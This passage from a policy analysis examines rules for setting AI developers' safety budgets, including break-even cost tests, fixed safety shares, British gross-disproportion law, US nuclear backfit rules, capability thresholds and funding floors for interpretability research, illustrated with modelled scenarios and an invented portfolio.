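People who could never agree on a probability may agree that it is above or below one of these lines. The lowest tournament estimate is a 0.01% chance by 2030 of a disaster that kills 800 million people. Even spread over ten years, that is 1 in 100,000 a year. Valuing each life at only $1.25 million gives a loss of $1,000 trillion, so the activity is worth twice its cost even on this very sceptical estimate. The experts in the 2026 survey gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7% a year. If that catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the bottom of their range, the activity would be worth slightly less than its cost. In this comparison, the definition of the disaster affects the result more than the forecaster's pessimism does.

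Jones applies a similar test to a whole economy. By his approximation, with the other inputs at their baseline values, some spending is worthwhile once the extinction risk over the decade exceeds about a third of 1%. A reader who is sure the risk is lower can reject the conclusion without disputing the rest of the model.

Break-even analysis also works fairly well when losses are heavy-tailed. If an activity would be worth its cost at a minimum loss that everyone accepts, the reviewer can approve it without knowing the average loss, since larger losses only add to its value. The test is less useful for rejecting requests, because an activity that fails at the minimum might still be worth funding when larger losses are counted.

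The reviewer must also decide whose loss to use. A developer that can lose at most $1 trillion breaks even at a probability of 1 in 200, while society, with $1,000 trillion at stake, breaks even at 1 in 200,000. If the true probability is between the two, the developer will refuse a request that society should want it to approve.

The larger difficulty is that almost any activity passes review if the possible loss is big enough. With the alarmed reviewer's figures, the expected loss is $10 trillion a year, so a $50 million activity breaks even if it removes one part in 200,000 of the risk. Nearly any manager could claim that much, including the manager of a test that no longer provides any information. That share is too small for any experiment to show whether the activity achieves it.

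The director can still compare activities that address the same catastrophe, because the disputed figures, its probability and the loss it would cause, cancel out. If one activity removes 1% of the risk for $50 million and another removes 0.6% for $20 million, the second removes 1.5 times as much risk per dollar. Gan found something similar when modelling whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from research into more capable models. The point at which the answer changed was the same whether the assumed chance of catastrophe was 75% or 25%. But this method works only for comparisons within the safety budget, not for deciding how large that budget should be, and it still requires evidence for the 1% and 0.6% estimates.

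## Funding rules that do not need a stated loss

A developer that cannot calculate how large its safety budget should be could follow a standing rule instead. Some rules reserve a share of spending for safety, some weight the cost test in favour of safety, and others exempt certain work from the test or start from a required result. Each rule lets the developer skip part of estimating the expected loss, but requires other information instead.

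### Fixed shares

The simplest rule is to spend a fixed share of a budget on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

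"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes that developers spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, but it does not derive that share from a calculation. The work that counts toward the target is broad, covering bias and defences against AI-enabled attacks as well as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could meet it and still do very little alignment research. No major developer appears to have adopted the target. OpenAI's 20% pledge came closest to a fixed share, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI kept it.

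If safety spending is set as a fixed percentage, the director does not have to estimate the probability and size of a loss every year, but whoever picks the percentage makes a rough estimate of both. In Jones's model, changing one input at a time moved the best level of spending from about 6% of output to almost 30%.

A company can cheat by relabelling ordinary work as safety, but it can also shrink the total from which safety's share is calculated. Suppose a company has promised to spend a third of its combined capabilities and safety research budget on safety, and it spends $600 million on capabilities and $300 million on safety. It then moves $300 million of the capabilities work into a "product development" budget, which leaves only $300 million of capabilities research in the total. The company can now keep its promise with $150 million of safety work, half of what it spent before.

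AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative proposal from August 2026, suggests minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The main aim is to slow AI development without cutting off the companies' revenue.

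The proposal deals with relabelling by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. An auditor then has to check only that the company published the work, not whether it was really about safety. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

Researchers who must publish everything may avoid the company's best code and newest methods, and so learn less about the models that matter most. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions to the publishing rule. Some safety work would always need one. Publishing a list of attacks that get past a misuse classifier, for instance, would help attackers at least as much as researchers. AI Futures Project would also start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities,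 and raise it once the arrangement worked.

### What a larger share might buy

Gan modelled what a larger safety share could achieve during a rapid advance in AI. The main assumptions are:

- AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything.
- At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The chance of permanently losing control of AI is then 75%.
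- Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month.
- A regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

Half of the normal learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

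Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, the results are:

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

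Starting with a high share works better because early knowledge reduces the danger in all the months that follow. Early compute is also worth less to customers, since the models are weaker. By the time the share reaches 5%, the developer has nearly six times as much compute as at the start, so the amount going to safety falls much less than the share does. A pledge of a fixed amount of compute could follow a similar pattern if the amount were large enough at the start.

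The fall from 75% to 51% is the result of a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that good regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and calculates when to do it. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the same kind of rule lowers the risk to 14%.

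Gan also asked what a regulator loses by committing to constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan tested 13 possibilities, such as safety research being more or less productive, or its lessons carrying over poorly to stronger models. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capabilities, the early choice left the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the risk under the best constant shares tested. In the other three, the gap could reach 5.9 points, assuming customers could use all the compute that research no longer needed at the end. Safety work in those cases brought better models to customers sooner, so extra safety compute took less away from them, and a regulator who had known this would have set aside more compute for safety.

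On these assumptions, doubts about how well safety research works are a poor reason to delay a commitment, and a weaker one than doubts about its side effects on capabilities. But the chosen rule was compared only with other constant shares, and it does not guarantee safety. In one case, where the danger continued after the 18 months, it left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

### Gross disproportion

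British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Employers must take a safety measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether the Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Court of Appeal held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

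HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into arithmetic. The employer can refuse a measure only if:

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor, but as a rule of thumb its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing the risk is worth £9,283, so with a factor of 10 the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

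This rule still needs a probability and a loss, but it tolerates some error in both. The biology test failed an ordinary cost-benefit test when the model had only a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. In millions of dollars:

- Harm avoided: 0.005 × 0.80 × 2,000 = 8.0
- Cost of the test and of the delays it causes: 10 + 10.75 = 20.75
- Cost divided by benefit: about 2.6

A factor of 3 would make the developer run the test, but a factor of 2 would not. After an alarm, either factor would require the developer to delay the release. The chance of danger is then about 7%, so a delay avoids an average of $149 million of harm and costs $200 million. Requiring the delay anyway makes the developer's promise to act on the test much easier to believe.

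The rule does much less to settle disagreements about catastrophes. The sceptical reviewer in the earlier example valued a $50 million activity at $100,000, so even multiplying that value by 10 would justify spending only $1 million.

A company can game the rule by inflating its costs, so HSE refuses to count the cost of deluxe versions of a measure. If a company only postpones production, it can count the interest and any extra running costs, but not the full value of the output. A developer's $200 million estimate for a delay would need the same scrutiny, because much of that revenue might arrive later. If the true loss were $50 million, the ratio for the biology test would fall from 2.6 to 1.6, low enough that even a factor of 2 would require the test.

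One part of the British system avoids the calculation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to start from established good practice, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to fall below it. A similar rule could require an AI developer to fund whatever safety measures careful developers normally take. Applying it would require knowing what those measures are, and AI has few settled practices. The rule also would not require a developer to address a danger that every other developer neglected.

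Britain's nuclear industry complains of the opposite problem. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a 2025 government-commissioned review found the good-practice requirement had become too prescriptive, with its demands rising without a clear link to any increase in risk.

The UK is also reconsidering the gross disproportion test. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites a 2011 judgment in the country's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The nuclear review proposed replacing it with a broader test of proportionality. According to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026), the new test would consider, among other things, whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. That test would be lenient on AI developers, because they could all describe their next model as a desirable activity.

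The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Some related clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue by the end of September, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

### Two tiers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a cost test to some safety measures and exempts others. Its backfit rule covers new or changed requirements for plants that already have a licence. According to its guidance (NRC), the commission must first justify the change through a formal review. Under the rule (eCFR), it normally has to find that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

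Neither finding is necessary when a plant needs the change to provide "adequate protection". Under a related rule for storing spent fuel, which the website CustomsMobile reprints, the commission "will" require changes needed for adequate protection and "may" require further improvements that pass the cost test. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the backfit rule because it might have let cost influence what counted as adequate.

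An AI developer could do the same with its safety budget by funding essential work first and making everything else compete in a zero-based review. It could fund the essential work without estimating the cost of a catastrophe, but someone would still have to decide how much protection is enough. Nuclear regulators can base that judgement on decades of reactor operation, while an AI developer may have only months of experience with its newest model.

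People would also disagree about which activities are essential and which are improvements. A safety manager has an incentive to call an activity essential to avoid review, while a finance chief looking for savings has an incentive to call it an improvement. A written list, approved by the board before anyone submits a request, would at least stop them from reclassifying activities to suit this year's budget.

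### Required outcomes

A developer can also choose the result it needs and pay whatever that result costs. Developers say their frontier safety policies work this way. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the policy requires certain safeguards. Bengio and colleagues called for "if-then" commitments of this kind, with independent scrutiny, to cover the period before regulation is complete.

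People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment, because the expensive part applies only if the dangerous capability appears. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes something similar for AI research done by AI systems. If that research passed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to shift resources towards making it safer or using existing AI more widely.

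The earlier example of three safeguards shows how a threshold sets a budget. The three layers together missed 5.0% of attempts, or 2.6% after the developer replaced one of them. If policy allows at most 3%, the developer must buy the replacement or hold back the model. If policy allows only 1%, neither set of layers is good enough, and the developer has to wait for a better one.

A funding rule based on the miss rate requires a reliable measurement of that rate, but no estimate of how likely or costly a catastrophe is. A limit on risk itself is more demanding because someone has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, though still not the loss. AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and let the government cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

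The 1% figure also shows that a threshold need not be safe. The group based it on how much the United States might reduce the risk while staying ahead of China. For comparison, the group cites a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

A developer can game a threshold by cutting its evaluation budget, which makes it less likely to discover that a model has crossed the threshold and so less likely to have to pay for safeguards. The tests that trigger a commitment therefore belong among the essential work in a two-tier budget. Bengio and colleagues add that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so the threshold should be well below the level that would cause harm. A developer that wrote its own policy can also rewrite it when compliance becomes expensive.

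Thresholds do little to protect funding for research that no current safeguard depends on. AI Futures Project concedes that a cap on near-term risk may not give companies enough reason to fund long-term safety research. In the invented portfolio, interpretability research has this problem.

### Putting a floor under interpretability

The director of the invented portfolio had $35 million left after funding the five minimum levels, and spent none of it on interpretability. Suppose the board now applies a two-tier rule. The essential tier contains all five minimums, plus another $10 million to protect interpretability at $15 million. That leaves $25 million for the ranked increments. Monitoring, evaluations and outside evaluators take $20 million, and the $15 million classifier increment no longer fits. The last column of the table shows what happens if the board also decides that classifiers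 are essential at their current level:

| Activity | No floor ($ million) | Interpretability protected ($ million) | Classifiers protected too ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Capability evaluations | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Outside evaluators | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misuse classifiers | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Interpretability research | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Unspent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
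| Total | 85 | 85 | 85 |

To meet the interpretability floor, the developer gives up $15 million of classifier work for $10 million of research, with $5 million left over. If the classifier manager can offer a useful $5 million step, the developer gives up only $10 million of classifier work. The board still can't say what the research is worth, but it can decide whether it wants the research more than the classifier work it would give up.

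If the board also protects classifiers, evaluations are cut instead, to their $10 million minimum. That would be a strange choice for a developer whose safety policy depends on its tests. Each activity the board protects leaves less money for the others, and protecting all five at their current levels would cost $105 million. The board would then have to raise the budget or admit that some of the work was not essential.

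The board should have a reason for setting the floor at $15 million. For example, that amount might pay for the smallest team that could keep the work going. Executives may treat the floor as a maximum if they decide that $15 million is all interpretability will ever need. Other teams may also try to charge their own work, such as a tool for fixing slow training runs, to the protected budget. The floor should therefore protect the total and leave individual projects to compete for it. If the floor expired, perhaps after three years, the board would have to decide whether the research still needed protection.

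### Rotating review

A developer could also limit zero-based review by rotating it, as Georgia did when it brought the method back. Each year, a few activities would get a full review and the rest a short update. The invented developer has 40 packages, each of which takes 40 hours to prepare and defend. It could fully review ten of them each year in rotation, so that every activity is covered at least once every four years, and add the four others that had changed most. If the remaining 26 took two hours each, the whole process would take 612 hours a year instead of 1,600.

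Rotation doesn't require anyone to put a value on a catastrophe when deciding what to review, but someone has to notice which activities have changed. Reviewers should also schedule linked safeguards for the same year.

A manager who knows the review schedule can neglect an activity for three years and tidy it up for the fourth. Choosing the ten packages at random would prevent that, but nearly a third of the activities would then go four years without such a review. A fixed schedule with a few surprise reviews is probably better. The board's safety committee could choose the surprises, because a director might avoid favourite projects.

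Reviewers should also examine protected activities when their turn comes. A reviewer who found that the interpretability team was repeating old experiments could not take back its $15 million before the funding floor expired, but could require the team to spend the money on other work.
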